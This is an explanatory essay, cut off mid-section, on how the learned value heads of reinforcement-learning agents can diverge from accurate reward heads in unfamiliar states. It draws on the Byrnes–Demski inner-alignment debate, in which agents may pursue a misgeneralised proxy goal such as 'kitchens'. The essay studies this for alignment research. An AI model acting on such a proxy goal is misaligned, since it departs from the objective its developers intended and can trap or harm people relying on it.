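# When a learned value estimate departs from an accurate reward model in unfamiliar states

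## Reward heads, value heads and how each is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. Many agents make two separate predictions. The reward head, an output of the agent's neural network, predicts the current reward. The value head, or critic, predicts how much reward lies ahead. Training fits the reward head to recorded rewards, but it fits the value head largely to its own estimates for later states. The two heads can agree about every state the agent met in training and still disagree about unfamiliar ones.

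In an invented example, a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 for each piece of litter it drops in a bin. Every kitchen in its training building had litter and a bin, so its value head learned to rate kitchens highly. The robot then moves to another building and enters a kitchen with no litter or bin, and the door locks behind it. Its reward head correctly outputs 0 for the room and for everything the robot could do there, but its value head outputs 8, even though the robot will never earn another reward.

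The value estimate of 8 could be a bad forecast, like those any network makes on unfamiliar input. It could also reflect the agent's real goal, which would mean that training for binned litter produced an agent whose goal is kitchens. Or neither head might show what the agent's goal is, because the goal lies in the policy, which picks the actions. Choosing between these readings requires care about what each head estimates and what training determines in each.

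### What the two heads estimate

A state s is the situation the agent is in, an action a is what it does there, and a policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. After each action the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, where a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

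r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor sets how far ahead the agent's value estimates reach. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) uses γ = 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, defines the agent's objective as finding the policy with the highest V at the starting state.

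A value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. If the robot gets better at finding litter, the correct V of a littered corridor rises, while the reward for binning one piece stays at 1. The value head has to learn a quantity that shifts as the agent improves, unlike the fixed quantity the reward head learns.

### The two losses

A loss is the number that training pushes down. For one recorded step (s, a, r, s′), and in plain squared-error form, the two losses are:

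reward loss = (R(s,a) − r)²

value loss = (V(s) − [r + γV(s′)])²

The reward head is trained by ordinary supervised learning. Its label r comes from the environment or a human rater, and the network's outputs cannot change it. The value head's target, r + γV(s′), also includes the head's own discounted estimate for the next state. Training a value estimate towards a target that contains another estimate from the same learner is called bootstrapping.

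Value targets differ in how much they bootstrap. A Monte Carlo target uses no estimate, only the return the agent collected up to the end of the episode. A multi-step target adds up n recorded rewards and then adds an estimate, γⁿV(sₙ). Increasing n reduces the estimate's weight, but slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.997, an estimate sixteen steps away still has a weight of about 0.95. The λ-return, which the Dreamer agents use, is a weighted average of targets of different lengths.

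Two techniques keep the process stable. A target network is a slowly updated copy of the value head that supplies V(s′), so the target does not change sharply with every update. A stop-gradient treats a quantity as a constant when computing an update. Applied to the target, it makes the update move V(s) towards r + γV(s′) without also moving the target towards V(s). Neither technique adds outside information about whether the target is right.

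### Why the heads should not be equal

A value head isn't supposed to match its reward head, so a difference between them doesn't by itself explain the robot's trouble. Suppose reward equals height above the ground and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent has just tipped over the top of a slide at height 3, and it will pass heights 2 and 1 before staying on the ground permanently. Its reward is 3 and its value is 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61. Another agent sits permanently on a bench at height 1. Its reward is 1 and its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The slide has the higher reward but the lower value, and both heads are right. Confusing reward with value is common, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts it first in a list of practical pitfalls.

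It is just as common for a state to have zero reward and positive value. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action drops it into a dead end. Only the last link gives a reward. The earlier links have positive value because the agent can still reach that reward, while the dead end has zero value. A perfect reward head outputs 0 for both the earlier links and the dead end. So the reward head's 0 for the kitchen at this moment is not evidence against the value head's 8. The 8 is wrong because reward is 0 in every state the robot can still reach.

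What agreement between the heads does mean is that they satisfy the Bellman equation: V(s) = r + γV(s′), averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. The Bellman residual, or TD error, is the amount by which a step misses this:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

On the slide, V at height 2 is 2.9, and the residual is 3 + 0.9 × 2.9 − 5.61 = 0. A value head that copied the reward head would output 1 on the bench and leave a residual of 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. If the robot's value head outputs 8 all over the locked kitchen, the residual there is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8, and the two heads are inconsistent in the sense that this residual is not zero. Only a constant output of 0 would make it zero.

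Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) recall in *Proper Value Equivalence* that if we start with any function of states and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side of the equation, the result converges to the policy's true value function. This guarantee assumes the true rewards and transitions and an update at every state.

### What anchoring protects

An anchored reward head is one whose meaning two things hold in place: supervised labels, and a block on gradients from other losses. (Yann LeCun's proposed agent architecture goes further and hard-wires part of its cost module, next to a trainable critic.)

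The labels matter because accurate values alone do not determine what a reward head outputs. Suppose a state gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value 10, so that with γ = 0.9 its own value is 9. A model in which the same state gives a reward of 9 and leads to a state with value 0 produces the same value. Grimm and colleagues prove a much more general result. Several different models, each a reward function paired with a set of transitions, can give correct values for every possible policy, and planning with any of them still yields an optimal policy. A model can therefore produce good values and good behaviour even when its reward output differs from the true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that nothing keeps a model fitted only to value targets accurate once the policy drifts.

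The block on gradients matters because the reward and value heads usually read the same latent state, an internal vector that an encoder network computes from the observation. If the value loss can change the encoder, it can change the reward head's input. Reward labels correct any resulting errors only on recorded states. *DayDreamer* (2022), which ran a Dreamer agent on physical robots, keeps actor and critic gradients out of the world model on the grounds that they would cause "incorrect and overly optimistic model predictions".

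Anchoring determines which quantity the reward head estimates, but the reward head is a neural network too and can still fail on strange inputs. The kitchen case assumes that it has not failed. Anchoring does not directly affect the value head. No label gives the correct V for the locked kitchen, and blocking value gradients from the reward head does not limit what the value head outputs.

### Both heads in TD-MPC2, MuZero and Dreamer

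Three lines of agents have both a reward head and a value head. All of them learn a world model, a network that predicts what follows an action, but they differ in how well they shield the reward head.

TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) built for continuous control tasks such as simulated walking and grasping, has five parts: an encoder h, a latent dynamics model d, a reward head R, a value head Q and a policy p. A single loss trains the first four together. Over a short stretch of recorded experience it reads

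L = Σₜ ρᵗ [ ‖z′ − sg(h(s′))‖² + CE(r̂, r) + CE(q̂, q) ]

with q = r + γQ̄(z′, p(z′))

The first term compares z′, the dynamics model's prediction of the next latent state, with the encoding of the actual next state; sg marks a stop-gradient. The second term fits the reward head's output r̂ to the recorded reward r. The third fits the value head's output q̂ to the bootstrapped target q, which is computed with a target network Q̄, a moving average of Q. CE is cross-entropy, a classification loss that replaces squared error after the method sorts rewards and values into bins on a logarithmic scale. The weight ρ makes later steps count for less. Hansen and colleagues write this weight as λ; ρ is the symbol in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a research platform that gives the same training loop as pseudocode. In practice there are five Q-functions, and the target uses the lower of the estimates from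 two picked at random.

In TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues let the policy's loss update only the policy. But the loss as written has no stop-gradient between the value term and the encoder, so value errors change the same latent states that the reward head takes as input. The reward head is trained on labels but isn't isolated from value errors, which makes it half anchored by the definition above.

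TD-MPC2 chooses actions by simulating candidate action sequences in its world model. It scores each sequence by summing the predicted rewards over the horizon and adding the leaf value, which is the value head's estimate for the final state. Chang and colleagues say the horizon for such agents is usually three steps. With that horizon, only the value head accounts for rewards after the third step.

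The design is still in use. Newt, a 2026 successor, trains one language-conditioned world model across hundreds of tasks and keeps reward prediction and value estimation within the shared architecture, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) train both heads on the dynamics model's predicted latent states as well as encodings of real observations. The reward head must output the true reward even when the predicted latent state is wrong, so it learns to compensate for the dynamics model's errors. Its labels are still as reliable as before, but the function it learns now depends on that particular dynamics model.

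*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which has a dynamics function that outputs the reward and the next hidden state, and a prediction function that outputs a policy and a value. Its loss sums reward, value and policy terms and trains all the components jointly, so its reward head, too, has labels but is not trained separately. The reward target is always the observed reward, while the value target depends on the domain. For Atari games, it is a multi-step target that ends in a bootstrapped estimate from the agent's own search. For board games, it is the final result, a Monte Carlo target without bootstrapping. *SkyNet* (2026), a recent descendant for games with hidden information, keeps the summed loss and the multi-step bootstrapped targets.

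The Dreamer agents isolate the reward model from value learning the most. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) explains that DreamerV2 keeps the world model, including the reward predictor, fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their gradients do not change its representations. Dreamer 4 trains in separate phases. It first learns to predict video, then fits its reward head to the rewards in a fixed dataset, and only then adds a value head. In this last phase, Hafner and colleagues freeze the large shared network and update only the policy and value heads. They report that updating the whole network improves results slightly but takes more compute, and that the reward, dynamics and prior policy losses must then still be applied to preserve what those parts do. This suggests that continued training on reward labels can substitute for isolation, at least on the data that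 has those labels.

The agents also differ in where the r in the value target comes from. TD-MPC2 uses the recorded reward, and its reward head supplies no part of the target. MuZero's multi-step target for Atari also adds up recorded rewards, but the search estimate at its end uses the reward head's predictions for the moves the search tries. Dreamer 4 trains its value head on imagined sequences, which have no recorded rewards, so the reward head supplies them. EfficientTDMPC also computes its value targets with the learned reward and dynamics models. DreamerV3 trains its critic on imagined sequences at full weight and on replayed sequences, with their recorded rewards, at a weight of 0.3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). In these designs, an accurate reward head gives the value head accurate rewards to train on for the states that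 the imagined sequences reach. At the last step of an imagined sequence, however, Dreamer's target is only the value head's own output.

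## Why a correct reward head leaves values undetermined in unseen states

The three readings of the robot's 8 share some mathematics. If a value head satisfies the Bellman equation in every state, with the true rewards and transitions, then all its estimates are correct. Subtracting the true values from both sides of the equation shows that the error in each state equals γ times the average error in the states that follow. The largest error is then at most γ times itself, and because γ is below 1, it must be zero.

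That argument applies only if the equation holds in every state. A training dataset contains only some states, and if it lacks one that the policy goes on to reach, infinitely many value functions satisfy the equation on the data.

### A missing successor

Take a dataset with one recorded step, in which the agent moves from A to B and earns a reward of 0. Nothing in the dataset shows what follows B. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation puts one condition on two unknowns:

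V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × V(B)

For any number c, the residual is zero when V(B) = c and V(A) = 0.9c. With c = 10, the value head outputs 10 for B and 9 for A. If every later reward is 0, both true values are 0, so the head overestimates B by 10 and A by 9 even though its training loss is zero.

A more accurate reward head would not determine V(B). Suppose it correctly outputs 0 for B and every other state. V(B) should then equal 0 + 0.9 times the value of whatever follows B, but that value is also unknown. Determining V(B) requires a transition. One recorded step from B back to B with reward 0 gives V(B) = 0.9 × V(B), so V(B) must be 0. A world model could supply the missing steps for the reward head to score, but it would have to continue until the episode ends, the path loops, or discounting makes the rest negligible.

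Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* If the policy can get from a recorded state-action pair to an unrecorded one, some value function satisfies the Bellman equation on the whole dataset but is wrong on part of it. Conversely, the residual can be large where the value is correct. If V(A) = 0 and V(B) = −10, the recorded step has a residual of −9, even though the value head is correct at A, the only state from which the dataset records a step.

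In practice, c comes from the network's initial weights and how it generalises. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) formalises this for values stored in a table by treating each unrecorded state-action pair as a step into an artificial end state, with a reward equal to the initial value estimate. That estimate thus acts as a reward, and bootstrapping passes it back to the recorded states. A real network won't necessarily output 10 for B. If it has learned from other data what dead ends look like, it may output something close to 0. The mathematics shows only that the recorded step fits both values equally well.

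The same gap occurs in working agents. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset and from short simulated sequences that start at states in that dataset. Some states can appear only at the last step of such a sequence. Training uses the values of these states as targets but never updates those values, as with B.

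Sims and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the true one. The score of a leading method called MOBILE fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on one dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and from 115.2 to 7.7 on the matching dataset for the two-legged Walker2d. For HalfCheetah, it fell only from 108.2 to 84.9. Their explanation is that MOBILE's penalty for uncertain simulations had happened to steer the agent away from the untrained states, and a perfect model reduces that penalty to zero. To test this, they built a small two-dimensional environment in which the standard procedure failed in the same way. Supplying correct values at only the untrained states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, fixed the failure.

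### How small residuals hide large errors

Even with no data missing, a small residual can go with a large value error. The error in a state equals the Bellman error there plus γ times the expected error in the next state. (Bellman error is the expected residual with its sign reversed, so it is positive where the value is too high for its target.) Applying this rule repeatedly turns the value error into a discounted sum of all the Bellman errors ahead. If each of them is 0.1, the value error is

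0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − γ)

This is 1 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 0.99, and about 33 at Dreamer 4's γ of 0.997. The same sum applies when a slightly biased reward head supplies the rewards for value targets. If it outputs 0.1 too much at every step, then at γ = 0.99 the correct solution to the Bellman equation with those rewards is 10 too high.

By the same formula, a large value error can produce a small residual. The locked kitchen's error of 8 gives a residual of −0.8 at γ = 0.9, but would give only −0.08 at γ = 0.99.

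When V(s) and V(s′) are both too high, most of the error cancels in the difference between them. Fujimoto and colleagues compare two value functions at γ = 0.99, one too high by 1 everywhere and the other off by 1 in a random direction at each state and action. Both have an absolute value error of 1, but the first has a Bellman error of 0.01 and the second has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. They also prove bounds on the average value error for a given average Bellman error. For example, if the average absolute Bellman error along the policy's own path is 1 and γ is 0.99, the average value error is between about 0.5 and 100.

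Fujimoto and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice on five simulated robot tasks. They trained value heads to predict the returns of a fixed expert policy, using three methods:

- Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) reduces the squared residual directly, changing both V(s) and the estimate inside its target.
- Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the target still during each update, as a target network does.
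- Monte Carlo training fits the recorded returns.

When trained on a million steps of the expert's own behaviour, BRM generally had the lowest Bellman errors and the highest value errors. To isolate cancellation, another experiment used a single training run of up to 1,000 steps with no successor state missing. On Hopper, BRM then had an average Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 5.54, a ratio of 77 out of a theoretical maximum of 100. Monte Carlo training had a larger Bellman error of 0.36 but a much smaller value error of 0.50.

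They then trained on data from noisier versions of the expert. This data lacks many of the steps the expert would take. The results for Humanoid, a simulated human figure, were as follows, with Bellman errors given as mean squares and value errors as fractions of the average true value.

| Training data | BRM Bellman error | BRM value error | FQE Bellman error | FQE value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
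| Expert | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, FQE's values were far more accurate than BRM's, even though its Bellman error was about 7,000 times as large. Among heads trained with BRM, the correlation between Bellman error and value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 on the expert's own data, depending on the task. On data with noise 0.1, it ranged from −0.46 to −0.83, so a lower Bellman error there usually meant worse values. Bellman error can still help flag a wrong value, but its size is a poor measure of how wrong the value is.

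BRM's results overstate the danger for the agents in the previous section, which use target networks or stop-gradients and so are closer to FQE. But FQE still has the missing-successor problem. In the A-to-B example, an exact FQE update gives V(A) 0.9 times the error of V(B). If the network generalises well and outputs 1 for B, the error at A falls from 9 to 0.9, but if it outputs 10 for B, the error stays at 9. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that FQE depends on good generalisation during training, whereas supervised learning usually needs it only after training.

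### The reward that a value head implies

The Bellman equation normally takes a reward and gives a value, but it also works in reverse. For a Q head, define

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s′,a′)]

where E averages over the next state s′ and the policy's next action a′. This is the implied reward, the reward function for which the Q head would be exactly right. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use a version with an added bonus for varied behaviour. They prove that, for a fixed policy, every Q function corresponds to exactly one reward function and every reward function to exactly one Q. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the version without the bonus, which holds whenever γ is below 1.

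Substituting this into the Bellman residual, with the reward head's output R as the reward, gives

R(s,a) + γE[Q(s′,a′)] − Q(s,a) = R(s,a) − r_Q(s,a)

So the expected residual is the reward head's output minus the implied reward. If the robot's Q head outputs 8 for every action in the locked kitchen, its implied reward is 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8 per step. The value of 8 would be correct if the reward in the kitchen were 0.8 at every step forever. The reward head outputs 0, so the residual is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

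In the A-to-B example there is only one action, so Q and V are the same. The implied reward at A is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which matches the reward head. If B leads back to itself, the implied reward there is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, while the correct reward is 0. The two heads differ only at B, where no step was recorded.

The existence of an implied reward r_Q cannot show that the value head holds a goal, because every Q function has one, including that of a network with random weights. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q is, by definition, optimal for the implied reward, whatever its Q function is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the related point that fitting a Q function to an expert's behaviour and computing r_Q does not identify the expert's true reward. Implied rewards can still be informative. Garg and colleagues trained Q functions on expert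 demonstrations and found that the implied rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. Evidence that the value head holds a goal would have to come from the content of the implied reward, for instance if it followed some simple feature of the world across many unfamiliar states.

### Why V alone ranks no actions

A V head also has an implied reward, V(s) − γV(s′) for each step, but it gives no reason to prefer one action over another. Along any path, the discounted sum of these rewards is

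[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + …

Each term after V(s₀) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the sum telescopes to V(s₀) − γⁿV(sₙ) after n steps. If V is bounded, the second term shrinks to zero as n grows, so every path from s₀ has the same total, V(s₀).

Suppose the robot stands in a hall with V = 5 and can move permanently to a kitchen with V = 8 or a storeroom with V = 2. With γ = 0.9, moving to the kitchen has an implied reward of 5 − 7.2 = −2.2. Staying there has an implied reward of 0.8 per step, which is worth 7.2 from the hall, so the total is 5. Moving to the storeroom has an implied reward of 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. Staying there has an implied reward of 0.2 per step, which is worth 1.8 from the hall, so the total is also 5.

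The same cancellation underlies potential-based shaping, which adds rewards to speed up training without changing which policies are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it from this sum and corrects a common misstatement by showing that individual steps around a loop can still carry positive shaping rewards, although no policy can raise its discounted total by going around the loop. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) treats the added rewards as the gradient of a potential, like changes in height on a hill, where the total change between two points doesn't depend on the route.

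V can still influence the agent's choices when combined with a planner. A one-step planner adds each move's immediate reward to the discounted leaf value, which it uses as a forecast of later rewards. If both moves have a reward of 0, the kitchen scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the storeroom scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the planner picks the kitchen. A Q head scores each action directly, so it doesn't need this lookahead.

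### Wrong values and stale values

A value estimate can be wrong because it was never a good estimate, or because it was correct for an earlier environment or policy that has since changed.

The robot's estimate of 8 for the locked kitchen was never good, but an estimate can also start out correct and become stale. Suppose a kitchen in the training building has no litter but leads to a littered corridor with a value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen's correct value is 9. If someone then locks the door permanently, the correct value drops to 0, but the value head still outputs 9. The reward head remains correct because the kitchen's reward stays 0.

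Implied reward can distinguish a stale value from one that was always wrong. In the training kitchen, the implied reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 under the old transitions, as it should be, and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the new ones. A stale value is consistent with the reward head under the old transitions, while a value that was always wrong is inconsistent with it under both, unless the error happens to satisfy the equation, as it did in the A-to-B example. In practice the two cases can be harder to separate, because a network that cannot distinguish two kitchens must give them the same value, which may be right for one and wrong for the other.

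Rewards can carry over to new dynamics in a way that values do not. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026), two environments share a reward function but have different transitions, so the Q function must be recomputed for the second. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward can also fail to transfer if it includes values as shaping terms. These terms don't change the best policy under the dynamics in which the reward was learned. But if the reward depends only on the state and action, they still refer to the old next state after the dynamics change, and the best policy for the learned reward may no longer be best for the true one.

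Values can also become outdated when rewards change. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* with two terminal states, T1 and T2, which at first gave rewards of 4 and 2. They then cut the reward at T1 to 1 and let the agent train only in a small zone around T1. To adapt, the agent had to start heading for T2 from states it was no longer visiting.

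With γ = 0.9, a state five moves from either end state had an old value of 0.9⁴ × 4 = 2.62, and its correct new value is 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31. Before any retraining, each old value along the path to T1 is still 0.9 times the next, so the residual is zero at every step except the last, where it is 1 − 4 = −3. Checking residuals at the earlier steps would not reveal the error.

Wan and colleagues compared simple agents that kept their values in a table. Two learned the same kind of one-step model of rewards and transitions. The one that updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step adapted fully. The other updated only its current state, so states outside the T1 zone kept their old values, and the agent mostly wandered back and forth without earning any reward. A third agent updated random states but predicted rewards two steps ahead. It also failed, because a two-step prediction depends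 on what the old policy would do at the second step.

The evidence from larger agents is less clear. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that MuZero adapted better than a standard agent without a model but fell well short of ideal. Wan and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to MuZero updating values only for states it visits. DreamerV2 also failed their test, but its reward head was wrong. When it kept its old experience, it overestimated the new reward at T1, and when Wan and colleagues cleared that experience, it learned the reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), DreamerV2 did adapt when its replay buffer discarded old records only near new ones. This suggests DreamerV2's imagined sequences can update outdated values in places the agent no longer visits, provided the reward head is correct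 in those places.

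## The view that the gap is a prediction error

The simplest reading of the robot's value estimate of 8 is that the value head made a bad forecast. The value head estimates future reward, and the locked kitchen holds none, so the estimate is wrong. People who hold this view accept that the robot may end up stuck in the kitchen, but they deny that the 8 shows a second goal competing with the reward.

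The way a planner uses the value head supports this view. In TD-MPC2, the leaf value estimates the rewards beyond the planner's horizon. If the planner looks further ahead, the reward head's outputs replace part of that estimate. Suppose the robot, with γ = 0.9, can bin one piece of litter now, for a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, or walk into the locked kitchen, where the leaf value is 8. With a three-step lookahead, the kitchen plan scores 0.9³ × 8 = 5.8, so the planner chooses it. With a thirty-step lookahead, it scores 0.9³⁰ × 8 = 0.34, so the planner chooses the litter, although neither head has changed. An agent whose goal was to get into kitchens would have no reason to drop the plan after a longer search.

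This depends on the discount factor and on the world model and reward head staying accurate for all thirty steps. At γ = 0.997, thirty steps reduce the kitchen's score only to 7.3, and the planner would need to look almost 700 steps ahead before the litter scored higher. So the value head's role may be to forecast, but in practice nothing in the agent ever checks the forecast.

### The Bellman equation as a standard of alignment

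A forecast can only be right or wrong against some standard, and a discussion under Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) produced a clear one. The post describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, could go wrong if developers build it from a learned world model, a value function, a planner and a reward function. Byrnes originally wrote that the value function might differ from the reward function, and called this the inner alignment problem.

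Abram Demski objected in the comments on Byrnes's post that the value function and the reward function should differ. He argued that we want a value function that solves the Bellman equation for a given reward function and world model, and that this gives "aligned with the reward" a precise formal meaning. Byrnes agreed that he had been careless, and the post now compares the value function with the sum of the rewards.

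Demski meant the equation used in value iteration, a method that computes values for the best available behaviour:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]]

Here maxₐ picks the action with the highest total, whereas the version in earlier sections averages over the actions the current policy takes. Suppose the robot stands beside a bin with litter in its gripper, and its policy is to walk away and never bin anything. A value of 0 is correct for that policy, but it doesn't satisfy Demski's version, which requires a value of at least 1 because binning the litter would earn a reward of 1.

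He allowed two versions of the standard, one relative to the agent's world model and a more idealistic one relative to the real world. A value head can meet one and fail the other. In the kitchen whose door used to open onto a littered corridor with a value of 10, if the world model still has the door open, a value of 9 solves the equation for that model. The value head then counts as aligned under the first version, even though the robot is about to trap itself, and the fault lies in the world model. In the original example, the value head fails both versions because the reward is 0 everywhere the robot can go.

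The criterion defines when a value is correct, but not what the value does inside the agent, and on that second point Byrnes kept his position. In the agent he has in mind, the planner uses the current value function to decide which imagined futures are good, so the value function works roughly like a utility function, a ranking of outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The reward function is then more like an outside process that changes this ranking from time to time. Both this view and the forecast view describe the same training algorithm, so the case for the forecast view depends on the criterion and also on some fact about how the agent uses its values, such as the way a longer lookahead displaces them.

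### Predictions that are never catastrophically bad

No trained network solves the Bellman equation exactly, so an exact solution is too strict a test. Later in the same discussion, Demski proposed a looser one. By his test, a value function is aligned if its predictions are good on average and have at most a very low probability of being catastrophically bad. In a formulation he admitted was rough, the learned value function V should be closer, by some measure of distance, to the exact solution V* than any altered version of V* that would have catastrophic downsides.

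The worst case needs its own condition because averages can hide it. If a value head is exact in 9,999 of 10,000 states and too high by 1,000 in the other, its average error is only 0.1. An agent that heads for the highest value it can reach will still go to that state.

"Very low probability" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the training data or to the states the agent enters once it acts on its value estimates. A state that is rare in the training data can become common once the agent acts if the value head overrates it, a familiar effect in research on overestimation. Demski's condition therefore offers protection only if it covers the states the agent will choose to enter.

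Byrnes's reply raises a problem with using distance at all. He imagined an AGI that does nothing whenever an action's expected value is below zero, instead of taking the least bad option. He would keep it away from urgent decisions. Safety then mostly requires the agent to give every catastrophic action a negative estimate. The agent would refrain from an action with a true value of −1,000 if it estimated −1, an error of 999, but might take an action with a true value of −5 if it estimated 1, an error of only 6. Byrnes pointed out that such an agent could have rather strange values and still avoid catastrophe, so closeness to the intended value function may be the wrong criterion.

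I think this is a fair criticism of the distance measure, but it doesn't refute the forecast view, because an estimate with the wrong sign is still a wrong prediction. Byrnes's example does show that a more accurate forecast isn't always safer to act on.

### Whether approximation errors add up to a goal

A second argument for the forecast view, about the effects errors can have, comes from a discussion of Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a proposal to develop AGI that cares about others by testing it repeatedly in sealed simulations. One participant, most likely Cannell, defended the idea of an agent with a clear utility function module after an opposing commenter said he didn't know how to make one.

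The defender's example was a MuZero-like agent that seeks diamonds in a simulated world, a single AI with a world model, a planning engine and a utility function. The agent learns the world model, which the example assumes to be perfect. The planner may learn value estimates to save computation but doesn't need them. Programmers write the utility function by hand, so learning can't distort it. The defender said that in the real world, errors can enter through the world model, planning with limited computing power, or the utility function. Errors in the world model and the planner are inevitable, but he claimed that they don't necessarily produce strong optimization towards the wrong utility function, and that they "can't really" do so.

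The opposing commenter argued that real domains don't come with perfect simulations. A quantity that predicts diamonds well in a restricted domain will differ from diamonds elsewhere, he said, and the differences add up when training pushes an AI hard to maximize that quantity. In his view, the closest thing to a utility function module in the example was the concept of predicted diamonds, together with the AI that contains it. Developers would then train another AI to pursue that concept. He had no clear idea of how the new AI's goals would be represented inside it, operate and direct its behaviour, so he saw no grounds for confidence that it would pursue diamonds robustly.

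The defender answered that people and deep learning agents manage to steer the future with imperfect world models, and that his design contains only one AI, with no second AI trained to pursue the first one's concept. This partly resolves the doubt, because if the planner scores long simulated futures with a hand-written function, we know the goal is in that function. But the answer depends on the design being able to work without learned values. TD-MPC2 needs them because, with its usual short horizon, the value head estimates all reward after the third step. The commenter's question about what directs behaviour therefore still applies to TD-MPC2.

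The claim about errors also combines the weak statement that approximation errors don't necessarily favour one wrong objective with the strong statement that they can't. If the errors are independent from room to room, they won't favour one. The robot would enter an overrated storeroom in one building and an overrated stairwell in the next, and no single goal would explain both. But training can give errors a pattern, and the strong statement doesn't follow from anything in the exchange. Every kitchen in the robot's training building had litter, so its value head may overrate every kitchen without litter. If it assigns a value of 8 to ten such kitchens, the robot will behave as though someone had added a bonus for kitchens to its reward.

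### Correction through experience

If the 8 is a forecast, experience should correct it. An agent that keeps learning goes to the states it overrates, earns less than its value head predicted, and lowers the estimate. In the simplest form of the update, a learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards its target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Experience corrects the inflated value, but bootstrapping slows the correction. Suppose α = 0.1 and the kitchen's value is 8. If the episode ends as soon as the robot enters, the target is 0 and each visit removes a tenth of the estimate, so it falls below 4 after seven visits. If the robot stays in the kitchen, the target includes the kitchen's own inflated value. With γ = 0.9, the target starts at 7.2, so each step removes only 1% of the estimate and halving it takes 69 steps. With γ = 0.99, halving it takes about 690 steps.

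The robot tends to visit states it overrates, which corrects those estimates, but it tends to avoid states it underrates. If its value head outputs 0 for a storeroom full of litter, the robot may never go in and discover the error. Correcting estimates that are too low therefore requires deliberate exploration.

Even after a visit, the update may change the wrong value, which Byrnes calls a credit assignment failure. The learning algorithm adjusts the value of whatever it implicitly infers caused the surprise, and that inference can be mistaken. His human example is the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date and thought she had found true love, when she was coming down with the flu. The robot's disappointing visit is consistent with a lower value for kitchens, for closed doors, or for the whole new building. If the update mostly lowers the value of the building,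 the robot will still overrate kitchens in other buildings.

The more basic limit is that the robot corrects its estimate only after the visit. That is tolerable if the robot can leave. In the locked kitchen, the estimate eventually approaches 0, but the robot remains locked in. If other robots trained on its records, a fleet might make the mistake only once, whereas isolated robots would each make it. Shared records still would not prevent the first visit, which in some cases does unacceptable damage by itself.

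This kind of correction also requires learning to continue after deployment. Byrnes thinks this is necessary for AGI, because a system that picks up a new idea in conversation, such as differentiating both sides of an equation, has to give that idea a value and adjust it as the idea proves useful or useless. Demski doubted this. He thought reinforcement learning had moved mostly towards offline training on fixed data, and he took the language model GPT-3 as a sign that enough varied training teaches a network to learn without further changes to its weights.

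If Demski is right, a network with memory might lower its estimate after one kitchen turns out worse than predicted, even with frozen weights, provided that training included similar cases. A frozen value head whose only input is the current state can't do this. It will still output 8 on the hundredth visit, but this is because learning has stopped, so it isn't evidence of a goal.

### Large errors and competence

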